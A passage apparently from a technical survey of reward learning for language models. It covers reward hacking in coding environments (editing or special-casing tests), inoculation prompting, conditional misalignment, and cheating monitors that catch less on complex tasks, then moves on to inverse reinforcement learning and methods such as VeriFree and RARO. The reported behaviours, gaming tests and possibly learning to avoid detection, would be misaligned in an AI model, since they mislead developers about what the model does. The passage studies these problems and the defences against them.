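The evidence on more serious misbehaviour is mixed. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b, a small open OpenAI model, in coding environments that rewarded hacks. Its cheating rate on the LiveCodeBench half of ImpossibleBench rose from 3% to 38%. In a separate evaluation of harmful actions by AI agents, it behaved slightly worse, but severe misalignment stayed near zero. The study used one small model, and every environment was hackable, so the result doesn't rule out wider effects in a larger model or a longer training run.

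Khursheed and colleagues also tested whether teaching a model good principles first would keep it from learning to hack. Versions trained on a written constitution, which included a rule against gaming evaluations, still learned to hack the coding tasks. Mixing in further training on the constitution, at about a quarter of each step, didn't reduce the hacking. The constitution training had more effect in situations unlike the ones where hacking had earned a reward. On single-turn writing tasks with an exploitable grading rule, these versions cheated about half as often as the model without this training.

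Another remedy is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that hacking is acceptable, or even ask for it. They leave this instruction out when people later use the model. The method is meant to teach the model to hack when asked without making hacking a general habit. In one version, from Jose and Stastny's *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), the prompt says that the training run is meant to find weaknesses in the environments, so hacking is helpful.

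According to an Anthropic study of this method, Tan and colleagues found in 2025 that it can prevent emergent misalignment, and Azarbal and colleagues found the same year that using it during reinforcement learning can reduce reward hacking. But it is hard to predict which prompt will work, and longer training sometimes weakened the effect.

Permission to reward hack apparently has to be in the prompt. Jose and Stastny trained a model on documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable, but this did not prevent misalignment once the model had learned to hack. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide misalignment until something in the context triggers it. Developers therefore need to test the finished model with prompts that resemble its training as well as with ordinary ones.

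### Changing the tests and the instructions

Hiding the tests is the most direct defence against special-casing, because a model can't copy expected values it hasn't seen. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, hiding them reduced cheating on the SWE-bench tasks to almost zero. It also lowered the models' scores on the original, solvable tasks, since tests also help a programmer find mistakes. Letting models read the tests but not change them restored those scores. Read-only access reduced cheating most for Claude Opus 4.1, which usually cheated by editing tests, but couldn't stop special-casing.

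Hidden tests also make unstated requirements more harmful. SWE-bench models never see the tests, so a model has no fair way to learn that its function must be called `get_annotation` if the description doesn't give that name. Each hidden test should therefore follow from the written description. Hiding tests also only works if the model can't access them, and METR's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol shows that developers can't assume this.

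Stronger tests catch more wrong programs, but tests that demand too much also reject correct ones. OpenAI concluded from its audit of SWE-bench Verified that perfect tests would check the required functionality in full, ignore unimportant details of the implementation and resist shortcuts. These aims conflict when people take tests from existing software, because the developers wrote those tests to check one particular change. Screening helps, but in the first review of SWE-bench Verified, three engineers checked each problem and still missed dozens of flawed ones.

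Clearer instructions can greatly reduce cheating with almost no effort. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% under a loose prompt to 1% under the strictest one, which told it to stop if the tests were wrong and not to shape its code around them. So some of the apparent cheating was probably a reasonable guess that the user wanted the tests to pass. Misunderstanding is a weaker explanation for the SWE-bench tasks, where strict wording lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

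Letting models end the task by asking for human help worked better there. It cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, and performance on solvable tasks fell only slightly. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less.

These results come from fully trained models. During reinforcement learning, a request for help gets no reward if only passing the tests is rewarded, so training would discourage it. A developer could reward valid requests, but would have to choose the size of that reward carefully. Bottman and Oblomkov's code models began calling correct programs buggy when the reward for reporting bugs was too high, and a model could similarly learn to report sound tests as faulty.

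### Repairing environments as hacks appear

Developers also inspect what their models do in training and fix the environments where they find hacks. Each fix removes an exploit before it becomes common in the model's behavior, and makes the reward more accurate. But developers can only fix the hacks they notice, and UK AISI's research agenda, *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation*, warns that the ones left are likely to be the hardest to catch.

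A calculation shows how that could happen. Suppose a set of environments contains ten obvious exploits and ten subtle ones. Each inspection finds an obvious exploit 90% of the time and a subtle one 10% of the time, and the developer repairs everything found. On average, the first inspection finds ten exploits, the second 1.8 and the third 0.9. About 7.3 of the original 20 exploits then remain, nearly all of them subtle, but the developer might conclude from this decline that over 90% of the problem has gone. Further training then rewards the model for finding the remaining exploits.

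AISI lists this as an open question and asks whether models trained this way will develop increasingly complex hacks. Current monitoring results give some reason for concern. Zhong and colleagues had two Claude models look for cheating in records of other models' work. The monitors caught 86% to 89% of it on the LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42% to 65% on the more complex SWE-bench tasks. Developers who used such monitors to decide what to repair would fix the simple environments first.

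The same difficulty makes it hard for a developer to interpret a drop in misbehaviour. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect more dangerous behaviour. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR therefore approves of OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning, because such training would put pressure on the model to hide its intentions.

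A second evaluator can catch some reward hacking. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* uses a deliberately weak evaluator for the reward and a strict one only for auditing. If the pass rate rises on the weak evaluator but not on the strict one, the policy has learned to exploit the weak one. Because the strict evaluator is kept out of training, the policy is never rewarded for fooling it, but hacks that fool both evaluators would still go unnoticed.

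## What can be learned about the reward from examples of good answers alone?

Proof checkers, answer keys and test suites can score any answer a policy produces. Many tasks have no such scorer, but experts have written many good answers to them, such as doctors' letters or replies from experienced support staff. The training data consist of questions, each paired with one good answer. The data include no scores or bad answers, and nobody grades what the policy writes.

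For the soda question, the data might contain the reply "They drank 22 of the 36 cans, so 14 are left." A learner can tell from this example that the reply is good, but not whether "14" without the working would also be good, or even whether an answer of 13 would be wrong.

### Many rewards fit the same answers

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring a reward from an expert's behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) identified the main obstacle, which they called degeneracy. Many different rewards make the same behaviour optimal. The simplest is a constant reward. If every answer earns the same amount, every policy is optimal, including the expert's.

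No experiment can rule out a constant reward, according to *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). An algorithm guaranteed to recognise an expert with no preferences would have to misjudge some experts who do have them. A developer can exclude constant rewards by hand, but other rewards still fit the expert's answers. If an answer ends in 14, the reward might accept any reply that ends in 14, any reply that ends in a number, or only the expert's exact sentence. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that several rewards usually fit even infinite data.

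Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward that separates the expert's policy most sharply from worse ones. This rule gives a definite answer, but the data contain no evidence that the reward it selects is the true one.

Assumptions about how the expert chooses can narrow the set. A common one is that the expert gives each answer with a probability proportional to e^reward. Under a constant reward, such an expert would answer completely at random, so any other behaviour rules that reward out, as *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out. For single answers, the reward must then be

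r(x, y) = log π(y | x) + c(x),

where π(y | x) is the probability that the expert gives answer y to question x, and c(x) can be any number for each question. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the general version for tasks with several steps, where the expert's behaviour determines the reward except for a "potential", which can be any number for each state. If every step's reward gains the potential of the next state, discounted for the delay, and loses the potential of the current one, the expert's behaviour stays the same. To remove most of the remaining freedom, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, require demonstrations of the same reward in sufficiently different environments, or from experts who discount the future at two different rates.

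The unknown c(x) is harmless here because it doesn't change which answer to a question is best. The assumption about the expert is a bigger problem. If an expert writes "14 cans" 70% of the time and "14" the other 30%, the formula gives "14 cans" a reward 0.85 higher, even if both are equally correct. The inferred reward measures how often the expert writes an answer, which in free text depends heavily on phrasing habits.

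### Copying the expert

A developer can also skip the reward and train the policy to imitate the expert. Supervised fine-tuning does this by adjusting the model to make the expert's answers as probable as possible, which is called maximum likelihood.

Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, set out when imitation is sure to work. Suppose that the expert's policy belongs to a known, finite class Π of candidate policies, and that the expert always gives a best possible answer. With m examples, the maximum likelihood policy then earns an average reward at most

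6 log(2|Π|/δ) / m

below the expert's, with probability at least 1 − δ, where |Π| is the number of candidates and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The policy achieves this by reproducing the whole distribution of the expert's answers.

Most tasks don't require a policy to choose the same answers as the expert. An olympiad problem has an enormous number of correct solutions if we count those that differ only in wording or punctuation, and a contestant needs only one. In an extreme case, every answer to every question is correct. Any policy is then perfect without training, but no finite set of examples is enough to learn which answers a particular expert would choose on infinitely many questions.

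Joshi and colleagues therefore assume that the true reward belongs to a known, finite class R, and let the expert choose among good answers in any way. When the expert always answers optimally, this assumption is weaker than the one behind maximum likelihood, which is that the expert is simple.

A method that can learn from small reward classes can also learn from small expert classes, with the same number of examples. Each candidate expert has a corresponding artificial reward that accepts exactly the answers the expert sometimes gives, so the class of these rewards is no larger than the class of experts. Joshi and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of perfect on the real expert's artificial reward is also within ε of the best possible on the true reward.

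Many different experts can be consistent with the same reward. Suppose that ten questions have three correct answers each. One reward specifies all the correct answers, but an expert might use any non-empty subset of the three on each question. Even if every expert chooses evenly within the subset, there are 7^10, or about 282 million, possible experts. If the probabilities can be uneven, there are infinitely many.

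### Where maximum likelihood fails

Joshi and colleagues show with a small example that maximum likelihood can fail under the simple-reward assumption. Every question has two possible answers, 0 and 1, and the class contains two rewards. The reward r0 accepts only 0, while r01 accepts both. The true reward is r0, so the expert always answers 0, and both rewards fit every example.

Maximum likelihood here selects from all policies that give only acceptable answers under r0 or under r01. A maximum likelihood policy answers 0 on the training questions. Its answer to a new question doesn't affect the likelihood of the training data, so answering 1 gives the same likelihood as answering 0. If nearly all the test questions are new, a maximum likelihood policy can be wrong on almost every test question, however many training examples it had.

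This is a worst case, because the bad policy only ties for the highest likelihood. A neural network that had seen only zeros in training would very probably answer 0 on new questions too. But Joshi and colleagues also prove that maximum likelihood can fail without a tie. Suppose the developer considers only one policy for each reward, which chooses uniformly at random among the answers the reward accepts. On a single question, the true reward accepts 101 answers, and the expert always gives the same one. A rival reward accepts that answer and 99 wrong ones. The rival's policy gives the expert's answer with probability 1/100 and the true reward's policy gives it with probability 1/101, so each example raises the rival's likelihood relative to the true reward's. Maximum likelihood therefore selects the rival's policy, which is wrong 99% of the time, however many examples there are.

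### Answering well without finding the reward

Joshi and colleagues' algorithm avoids both failures by never choosing a single reward. It gives each reward in the class a weight, which starts at 1, and takes the questions one at a time:

1. For each possible answer, add up the weights of the rewards that accept it. Return the answer with the largest total.
2. Read the expert's answer.
3. Set the weight of every reward that rejects the expert's answer to zero.
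4. Double the weight of every reward that accepts the expert's answer but rejects the algorithm's.

The algorithm gets no feedback on whether its own answer was right. It doubles some rewards' weights as a precaution, because if the answer was wrong, the true reward is among them.

In the example with r0 and r01, the answer 0 has a weight of 2 and the answer 1 has a weight of 1, so the algorithm always returns 0 without having to determine which of the two rewards is true. A reward that accepts every answer is also harmless, because it adds the same weight to each one.

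The table shows the updates for a class of eight rewards, numbered 1 to 8, where reward 8 is the true one. Each round has a new question with two possible answers, A and B, and the expert always answers B. The table omits rewards whose weight has already dropped to zero.

| Round | Accept only A | Accept both | Accept only B | Weight for A | Weight for B | Algorithm's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
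| 1 | 1, 2 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 8 | 7 | 6 | A (wrong) |
| 2 | 3, 4, 5 | 6, 7 | 8 | 5 | 4 | A (wrong) |
| 3 | 6, 7 | none | 8 | 2 | 4 | B (right) |

After round 1, rewards 1 and 2 have zero weight and reward 8 has a weight of 2. After round 2, rewards 3, 4 and 5 also have zero weight, and reward 8 has a weight of 4, which is enough to outvote rewards 6 and 7 together in round 3. Without the doubling, A would have won that round by two votes to one.

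The number of mistakes is at most log₂|R|, which is 3 for this class. To prove this, let a be the total weight, in a given round, of the rewards that accept the algorithm's answer but reject the expert's, and let b be the total weight of those that accept the expert's answer but reject the algorithm's. The algorithm chose the answer with the most weight, and rewards that accept both answers count equally for each, so a is at least as large as b. The update removes a, adds b, and removes any rewards that reject both answers, so the total weight never exceeds its starting value, |R|.

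The true reward accepts every answer the expert gives, so the algorithm never sets its weight to zero, and the weight doubles at every mistake. After M mistakes it is at least 2^M. This weight can't exceed the total weight, so 2^M ≤ |R|, or M ≤ log₂|R|. In the table, the total weight starts at 8 and falls to 7, 6 and finally 4.

A plain majority vote among the rewards that fit the data can make far more mistakes than the weighted vote. Joshi and colleagues prove that the majority vote makes at most |R| − 1 mistakes, where |R| is the number of rewards in the class, and they construct classes in which it makes nearly |R|/2. With a million rewards, that would be about 500,000 mistakes, compared with at most 19 for the weighted vote.

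### How many examples are enough?

To get a policy for new questions, the developer runs the algorithm once through the m examples and keeps the version from every step. For each new question, the final policy picks one of these versions at random. If the expert always gives a best answer, this policy's average reward is below the expert's by at most

(16 log|R| + 12 log(2/δ)) / m,

with probability at least 1 − δ. With natural logarithms, a class of a million rewards needs about 5,300 examples to come within 0.05 of a perfect expert with 95% confidence. A class of a trillion rewards needs about 9,700. The number of possible answers doesn't affect the bound, and neither does the number of correct ones.

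For an expert who sometimes gives worse answers, the algorithm can't discard a reward after one disagreement. It multiplies each reward's weight by

(1 + γ)^(shortfall of its own answer) × (1 − γ)^(shortfall of the expert's answer),

where an answer's shortfall is how far it falls below the best possible answer according to that reward, and γ sets the size of the step. To come within ε of the expert's average reward, the algorithm needs a number of examples proportional to 1/ε if the expert is optimal, and up to 1/ε² if not.

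These results describe what can be learned from the examples in principle, but they don't yet give a practical way to train a language model. A reward model with N parameters of 32 bits each has up to 2^(32N) possible settings, so log₂|R| can be as large as 32N. For a billion parameters, the bound would require billions of examples. A direct implementation would also have to store a weight for every setting, which is impossible. Joshi and colleagues leave open how to approximate the algorithm and whether an approximation would beat supervised fine-tuning.

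### The limits of the guarantee

The theorem guarantees a policy that does nearly as well as the expert. If a support agent's replies solve the customer's problem 70% of the time, the policy is guaranteed to solve it almost 70% of the time. It might do better, but the data don't show which of the agent's replies failed. Reinforcement learning with a perfect verifier doesn't have this limit, because the verifier can mark an answer as correct even if no expert has given it.

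The true reward must also belong to the assumed class, since the proof relies on the true reward's weight doubling at every mistake. Suppose again that 0 is the only right answer, but that the developer's class contains only r01. Both answers then always have equal weight, so the algorithm may return 1 every time, and no example will show that 1 is wrong. Sometimes every reward in the class rejects at least one answer from a perfect expert, so all the weights drop to zero, which shows that the class lacks the true reward. A larger class can reduce the risk and takes few extra examples, because the bound grows with the logarithm of the class's size, but it makes the algorithm slower.

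### Earlier and later versions

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) showed that an algorithm can come close to an expert's performance even though it may never recover the expert's reward. The paper considered tasks such as driving, where it is hard to specify how much speed, distance and comfort should each count. It assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights. A policy with the same average features as the expert then earns the same average reward, whatever the weights are.

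In 2007, Umar Syed and Robert Schapire developed a method closer to Joshi and colleagues' algorithm. It also keeps a weight for each feature, finds the best policy for the weighted combination, and updates the weights by multiplication. Joshi and colleagues, who learned of this work while preparing their paper, believe it can be adapted to questions and answers, where it would need a number of examples proportional to log|R|/ε². Their own algorithm goes through the data only once, and needs only log|R|/ε examples, up to a constant factor, if the expert is optimal.

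*Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations* (Dewasurendra, August 2026) extended the guarantee to rewards with continuous parameters. Rounding the parameters to a grid makes the set of possible rewards finite, but a coarse grid causes a small loss on every question, and a fine grid makes the set very large. Even with the best grid spacing, the total loss over T questions can still grow like d log T for d parameters.

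Dewasurendra's algorithm turns each candidate reward into pass-or-fail tests of whether an answer is within 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on of the best possible, and combines all the tests in a single vote. The total loss is at most proportional to d, however many questions there are. For a reward that is a weighted sum of ten features, with a finite choice of answers to each question, the total loss stays below about 48 on a scale where the largest possible loss on one question is 1. If the expert is imperfect, the bound also includes a multiple of the expert's total loss.

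The general version still requires a lot of computation. Dewasurendra found an efficient exact version for rewards with a single unknown parameter and tested it on ten users' film ratings, and it beat two simpler methods.

*The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (Chakraborty and Ma, September 2026) showed that imperfect experts are much less of a problem if the policy may return two answers and only the better one counts. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, only one of which is right, and that the expert gives the right one 52% of the time. A policy that returns one answer has to learn which answer the expert gives slightly more often, and it needs on the order of 10,000 examples to come within one percentage point of the expert. A policy that returns both answers needs no examples, because one of the two is always right.

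Chakraborty and Ma prove that returning a single answer can require a number of examples proportional to 1/ε², while returning two or more requires a number proportional to only 1/ε, however bad the expert is. Returning k answers also divides by log k the part of the requirement that depends on the size of the reward class. The log k saving can disappear if the same policy must match the expert under every reward in the class.

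Somebody still has to pick the better answer, though, which was the difficulty in Brown and colleagues' experiments.

### Does a learned reward add any information?

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, ask why developers should learn a reward at all. Developers usually train a reward model on the data, then train a policy by reinforcement learning on that model's scores. By the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, processing data can lose information about its source but can't add any. The reward model is learned only from the data, and the policy's own answers contain no new human judgement. Training the policy directly on the data should therefore work at least as well.

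Swamy and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, learning a reward from examples and then optimising it with reinforcement learning gives exactly the same policy as maximum likelihood. Any policy π corresponds to a reward, log π(y | x). If reinforcement learning includes a bonus for keeping answers varied, the best policy for a reward r gives each answer a probability proportional to e^r, so the best policy for the reward log π is π itself. The result assumes that the reward models and the policies can express the same things and that training finds the exact optimum.

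This proof concerns comparisons between answers, but another of their theorems applies to expert answers alone. A method called SPIN treats the expert's answer as better than one from the current policy, and trains the policy to prefer the expert's. In a simplified, linear version, this adds a term that pushes down the probability of the policy's own answers. The average of that term is

Σ π(y | x) ∇log π(y | x) = ∇ Σ π(y | x) = ∇1 = 0,

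where the sums run over all answers y and ∇ is the derivative with respect to the model's parameters. Probabilities always add up to 1, so the extra term averages out to nothing, and the expected update is the same as in supervised fine-tuning.

In practice, learning a reward first often works better. Swamy and colleagues tested this on summaries of online posts, using people's comparisons between pairs of summaries. One set of policies learned directly from the comparisons. Another set also learned from a reward model, which ranked 25 new summaries of each post so that the policy could train on the best and the worst. Both sets used the same data, starting model and training algorithm. The policies that used the reward model clearly won in GPT-4o's judgments, and their lead stayed at about 10 to 12 points as the amount of data changed.

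Swamy and colleagues' explanation is that judging an answer can be easier than generating one. A program that judges a route through a maze only has to check that the route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a program that finds a route has to pick the right turn at every junction. If the rule for a good answer is simpler than the policy that produces good answers, a neural network may learn the rule accurately from fewer examples. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are best for some simple rule, a much smaller set than all policies, and so makes better use of the same information.

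They tested this explanation by removing the difference in difficulty between judging and writing. When the task was to write a two-word summary, the reward model improved the results by about one point at most. In another test, the score was the overlap with a human-written reference summary. Judging is then about as hard as writing, because a judge needs to know the reference summary and anyone who knows it can copy it. The reward model gave no improvement in this test. Other explanations fit the results less well. For example, the policy's summaries barely improved when it trained with the reward model on nearly three times as many posts, so the benefit probably didn't come just from having more samples.

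These experiments support the explanation without proving it. They cover one main task, with fairly small models, and two-word summaries differ from ordinary ones in more than how hard they are to judge. The explanation also implies that the advantage should vary between tasks, as the relative ease of checking did in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*

Joshi and colleagues' theorem is compatible with the information argument. Their algorithm gets no more information from the examples than maximum likelihood does, but it makes better use of the assumption that the reward belongs to a small class. Swamy and colleagues' proof of equivalence assumes that the classes of rewards and policies match, so it doesn't apply when the class of rewards is much smaller than the class of policies.

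Each comparison in the summary experiments also includes a worse answer, which expert answers alone don't provide. The experiments therefore can't show how large the advantage would be with only good answers. For that case, Swamy and colleagues cite work from 2024 and 2025 in which language models that learned a reward from demonstrations did better than models that only imitated the demonstrations.

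## How are language models trained when only expert answers are available?

Supervised fine-tuning, the usual way to train on expert answers, teaches a model what good answers look like. It teaches reasoning less well, because the data usually contain the expert's answer without the thinking behind it. If the expert's answer to the soda question is just "14", fine-tuning teaches the model to go straight from the question to the number.

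A reasoning model writes a chain of thought z before its answer a, and many chains can lead to the same answer. For the soda question, one chain might add up what all the guests drink, and another might subtract each guest's cans from 36. The probability that the model gives the expert's answer to a question q is a sum over all possible chains:

π(a | q) = Σ π(z | q) · π(a | q, z).

Maximum likelihood training would need this sum, which has far too many terms to compute. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible chains of just 100 tokens.

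A developer could instead ask the model to invent a chain of thought for each expert answer, then fine-tune it on the chains and answers together. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) tried this in *Escaping the Verifier* with a small Qwen model on number puzzles. The model solved 12.5% of the puzzles, compared with 40.7% after fine-tuning on the answers alone, probably because the chains of thought it invented were poor.

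Fine-tuning also trains the model only to continue the expert's text, but in use the model has to continue its own text, including any mistakes. Reinforcement learning avoids this mismatch by training the model on its own text, but it requires a reward.

### Rewarding chains that make the expert's answer likely

The policy's own probabilities can supply that reward. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced VeriFree, a method in which the policy writes a chain of thought and a program then adds the expert's reference answer. The reward is π(a | q, z), the probability that the policy assigns to the reference answer a, given the question q and the chain of thought z.

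On the soda question, the model might give "14" a probability of 0.9 after a chain with the correct count of 22 cans, but only 0.02 after a chain with a count of 25. Ordinary reinforcement learning would sample an answer after each chain and give a reward of 1 if it was correct and 0 if it wasn't. VeriFree uses the probabilities 0.9 and 0.02 as the rewards, which removes the randomness from sampling the answer. The average of this reward over the policy's chains equals the sum above, so training can estimate the sum from a few sampled chains. If only one string counts as correct, the sum also equals the average reward that an exact-match verifier would give.

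VeriFree also makes the reference answer more likely after each chain, in proportion to the chain's reward. Two earlier methods, JEPO and LaTRO, do this equally for every chain. If a chain concludes that there are 7 apples and the reference answer is 6, JEPO and LaTRO still train the model to write 6 after it. When Zhou and colleagues used JEPO on questions from many subjects, the chains shrank until they contained almost no reasoning, and the model performed worse than before training. On cleaner mathematics data, JEPO and LaTRO came within about five points of VeriFree.

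VeriFree raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro from 59.8% to 67.2%, while training with a small language model as the verifier raised it to 65.9%. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the two methods tied on MMLU-Pro, but VeriFree scored lower on GSM8K, at 76.2% against 81.7%.

In the VeriFree experiments, every reference answer was shorter than seven tokens. The method is less suitable for questions with many good answers, because it rewards only one wording. Suppose the reference answer is "14 cans" and, after sound reasoning, the policy writes "14" 95% of the time. The reward is then at most 0.05, even though nearly all the policy's answers are right. Gupta and Joshi argue that VeriFree replaces the false positives of a model-based verifier with the false negatives of exact matching. Adding equivalent answers to a mathematics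 dataset improved scores only slightly, but a number can be written in far fewer ways than a letter or an essay.

Long answers make this worse, because the probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If a policy gives every token of a 100-token answer a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.00003. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that a model learns nothing from VeriFree if it initially gives the reference answer almost no probability. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes logarithms of probabilities as more practical for long answers.

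*RLPR* (2025) uses the average probability of the reference answer's tokens as the reward, instead of their product. If the policy gives each token in a ten-token answer a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of 35%. If the policy then prefers a synonym for one word, and that word's probability drops to 0.01, the probability of the whole answer falls to 0.4%, but the average falls only from 0.90 to 0.81. According to Gupta and Joshi, RLPR's reward separates right from wrong answers on general questions with an area under the ROC curve of about 0.90, compared with 0.69 for a model-based verifier. The reward still gives too little credit to correct paraphrases.

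All these rewards measure how well a chain predicts one expert's words. If a chain leads toward a different but equally good poem, the expert's poem becomes less likely and the reward falls. Cai and colleagues (not the group that corrected for random verifier errors) tried two such rewards on poetry. The better one raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score only from 54.0 to 55.4 out of 100. One of the two could hardly have worked, because it gave the minimum reward whenever the expert's poem had a probability below about 1 in 22,000. Almost any poem is less likely than that, so nearly every chain got the same reward.

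### A critic that compares two answers

Cai and colleagues developed RARO (Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization), which learns a reward from expert answers while it trains the policy. RARO scores the policy's own answers, so the policy doesn't have to reproduce the expert's words.

With a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy for a reward r gives each answer a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(r/β). RARO looks for the reward whose best policy makes the expert's answers most likely. The gradient for improving that reward is

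(1/β) · (average of ∇r over expert answers − average of ∇r over policy answers).

The reward should rise for the expert's answers and fall for the policy's. If the reward r is the probability that a critic labels an answer as the expert's, following the gradient amounts to training the critic by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for each correct label. The policy receives a reward of 1 when the critic mislabels its answer as the expert's.

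This version was unstable in practice. A critic that sees one answer at a time has nothing to compare it with, and once the policy matches the expert, the critic can only guess. RARO therefore shows the critic an expert answer and a policy answer to the same question. The critic reasons about both and then picks the better one or declares a tie. The rewards are

critic's reward = 1[picks the expert's answer] + τ_crit · 1[tie]

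policy's reward = 1[picks the policy's answer] + τ_pol · 1[tie],

where 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. For mathematics, τ_crit was 0.55 and τ_pol was 0.6.

The tie option reliably gives the policy 0.6 for matching the expert. Without it, a critic comparing two equally good answers would have to guess, and the policy would get 0 or 1 by chance. The critic does better by declaring a tie whenever it is less than 55% sure which answer is the expert's. In one training run, it declared a tie in about 70% of comparisons.

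These rewards also discourage the critic from picking the policy's answer when it is better than the expert's, because the critic gets no reward for that choice. RARO therefore trains the policy to match the expert and gives it no reliable way to learn to do better.

### One training step

Suppose the task is to combine 20, 45, 10 and 23, using each number once, to make 24. The expert's answer is (45 − 23) + (20/10). The verdicts below are invented for illustration.

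1. The policy writes 16 chains of thought, each followed by an answer. Four answers are right, such as 45 + 20/10 − 23. Twelve are wrong, such as (20 + 45 × 2) − 23, which equals 87.
2. A program pairs each answer with the expert's and asks the critic to compare them. The critic declares a tie for the four right answers and picks the expert's answer over eleven of the wrong ones. It is fooled by the last wrong answer and picks that.
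3. The right answers earn 0.6 each, the eleven wrong answers earn 0, and the wrong answer that fooled the critic earns 1. The mean is about 0.21. RARO subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the advantages are +0.39, −0.21 and +0.79.
4. The program saves the 16 pairs in a replay buffer, which holds all the earlier pairs too. The critic then trains on a mixture of new pairs and pairs from the buffer. It earns 1 for picking the expert's answer, 0.55 for a tie and 0 for picking the policy's.
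5. A single GRPO update adjusts the model for both jobs, because the policy and the critic are the same language model with different prompts.

In this example, the wrong answer that fooled the critic has the largest advantage, so the policy will produce more answers like it until the critic learns to reject them. The replay buffer keeps the critic from forgetting the policy's old tricks. Without it, the policy cycled through tricks that fooled the critic, and the critic eventually called every comparison a tie. Sharing one model between the policy and the critic saves memory, and a training step takes only 15% to 32% longer than with an ordinary verifier. RARO also needs more steps, because the critic must first learn to judge answers.

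### How well does RARO work?

Cai and colleagues tested RARO with Qwen2.5 models on three tasks. Countdown is the number puzzle above, with GPT-5's solutions as the expert answers. DeepMath is a set of about 103,000 math problems, and they used only the final answers from it. The poetry task uses about 40,000 published poems, and GPT-5 wrote a short prompt for each one.

The table gives percent accuracy for Countdown and DeepMath. For poetry, it gives the percentage of test prompts on which GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to the published one. Iterative DPO trains the policy directly to prefer the expert's answers to its own.

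| Method | Countdown, 1.5B model | DeepMath, 7B model | Poetry, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.0 | 44.2 | 1.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 40.7 | 42.3 | 5.9 |
| Fine-tuning with invented reasoning | 12.5 | 48.6 | 5.1 |
| Iterative DPO | 40.4 | 36.9 | 5.1 |
| Probability of the expert's answer | 2.2 | 49.3 | 3.9 |
| RARO | 54.4 | 57.5 | 25.0 |
| Reinforcement learning with a verifier | 57.7 | 66.2 | none available |

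RARO beat the best other method that uses no verifier by 13.7 points on Countdown, 8.2 on DeepMath and 19.1 on poetry. On Countdown, the policy learned to try combinations, check them and start again when they failed. With twice as many reasoning tokens as in training, its accuracy rose to 61.3%, while the fine-tuned model stayed at 40.7%.

A real verifier still worked better than RARO, which achieved 94% of the verifier's improvement on Countdown but only 60% on DeepMath with the 7B model. A likely reason is that a critic can check a Countdown answer with simple arithmetic, while checking a DeepMath answer often means solving the problem. Neither task requires RARO, since the expert's answers or simple arithmetic can provide a reward, but both are useful tests because accuracy on them can be measured objectively.

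The poetry result is harder to interpret because GPT-5 was the only judge. Its preference for a poem is weaker evidence of quality than a correct answer to a mathematics problem, and human readers might disagree with it. GPT-5 had also written each prompt to fit the published poem, which gives that poem an advantage when GPT-5 judges how well a poem follows its prompt. The policy didn't train on GPT-5's verdicts, so it couldn't directly learn to exploit them. Training was also less stable on poetry, where the rewards of the policy and the critic rose and fell repeatedly.

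### Learning a reward from the expert's reasoning

Some datasets include the expert's reasoning as well as the answer. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) used such data to train a critic that scores the reasoning itself. The method, R-AIRL, estimates the probability D that a piece of reasoning is good and uses log D − log(1 − D) as the reward. The critic can score the reasoning once at the end, every 15 tokens, or at every token.

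The researchers tested R-AIRL with three models on GSM8K, medical questions and MMLU-Pro. With a single score at the end of each response, R-AIRL beat supervised fine-tuning in seven of the nine combinations of model and dataset, and did worse in two, both with Llama. The largest gain for Qwen2.5-7B was on GSM8K, where accuracy was 85.8%, compared with 70.1% for fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning with a real verifier did better than R-AIRL in all nine combinations.

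Scoring every token gives more detailed feedback but makes training less stable. Qwen2.5-7B reached only 38.4% on GSM8K when trained with these scores. Token scores are better suited to finding mistakes. When the researchers inserted one arithmetic error into a correct solution, the Llama critic's largest drop in reward was within one token of the error 66% of the time, compared with about 12% by chance. The inserted errors resembled artificial errors in the critic's training data, so the critic might not locate natural errors as well.

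R-AIRL also depends on a simple form of verification. It sorts the policy's reasoning into good and bad examples by checking whether the final answer matches the expert's. The method therefore suits questions with short answers, and would need another way to sort examples for tasks such as writing letters or poems.

### Choosing among samples with a learned reward

A reward learned from demonstrations can also score the candidates in best-of-N sampling. Sun and van der Schaar did this in *Inverse-RLignment* (2024) with a classifier trained to separate two sets of answers. According to Cai and colleagues, the classifier worked well, though the study did not cover tasks that need much reasoning.

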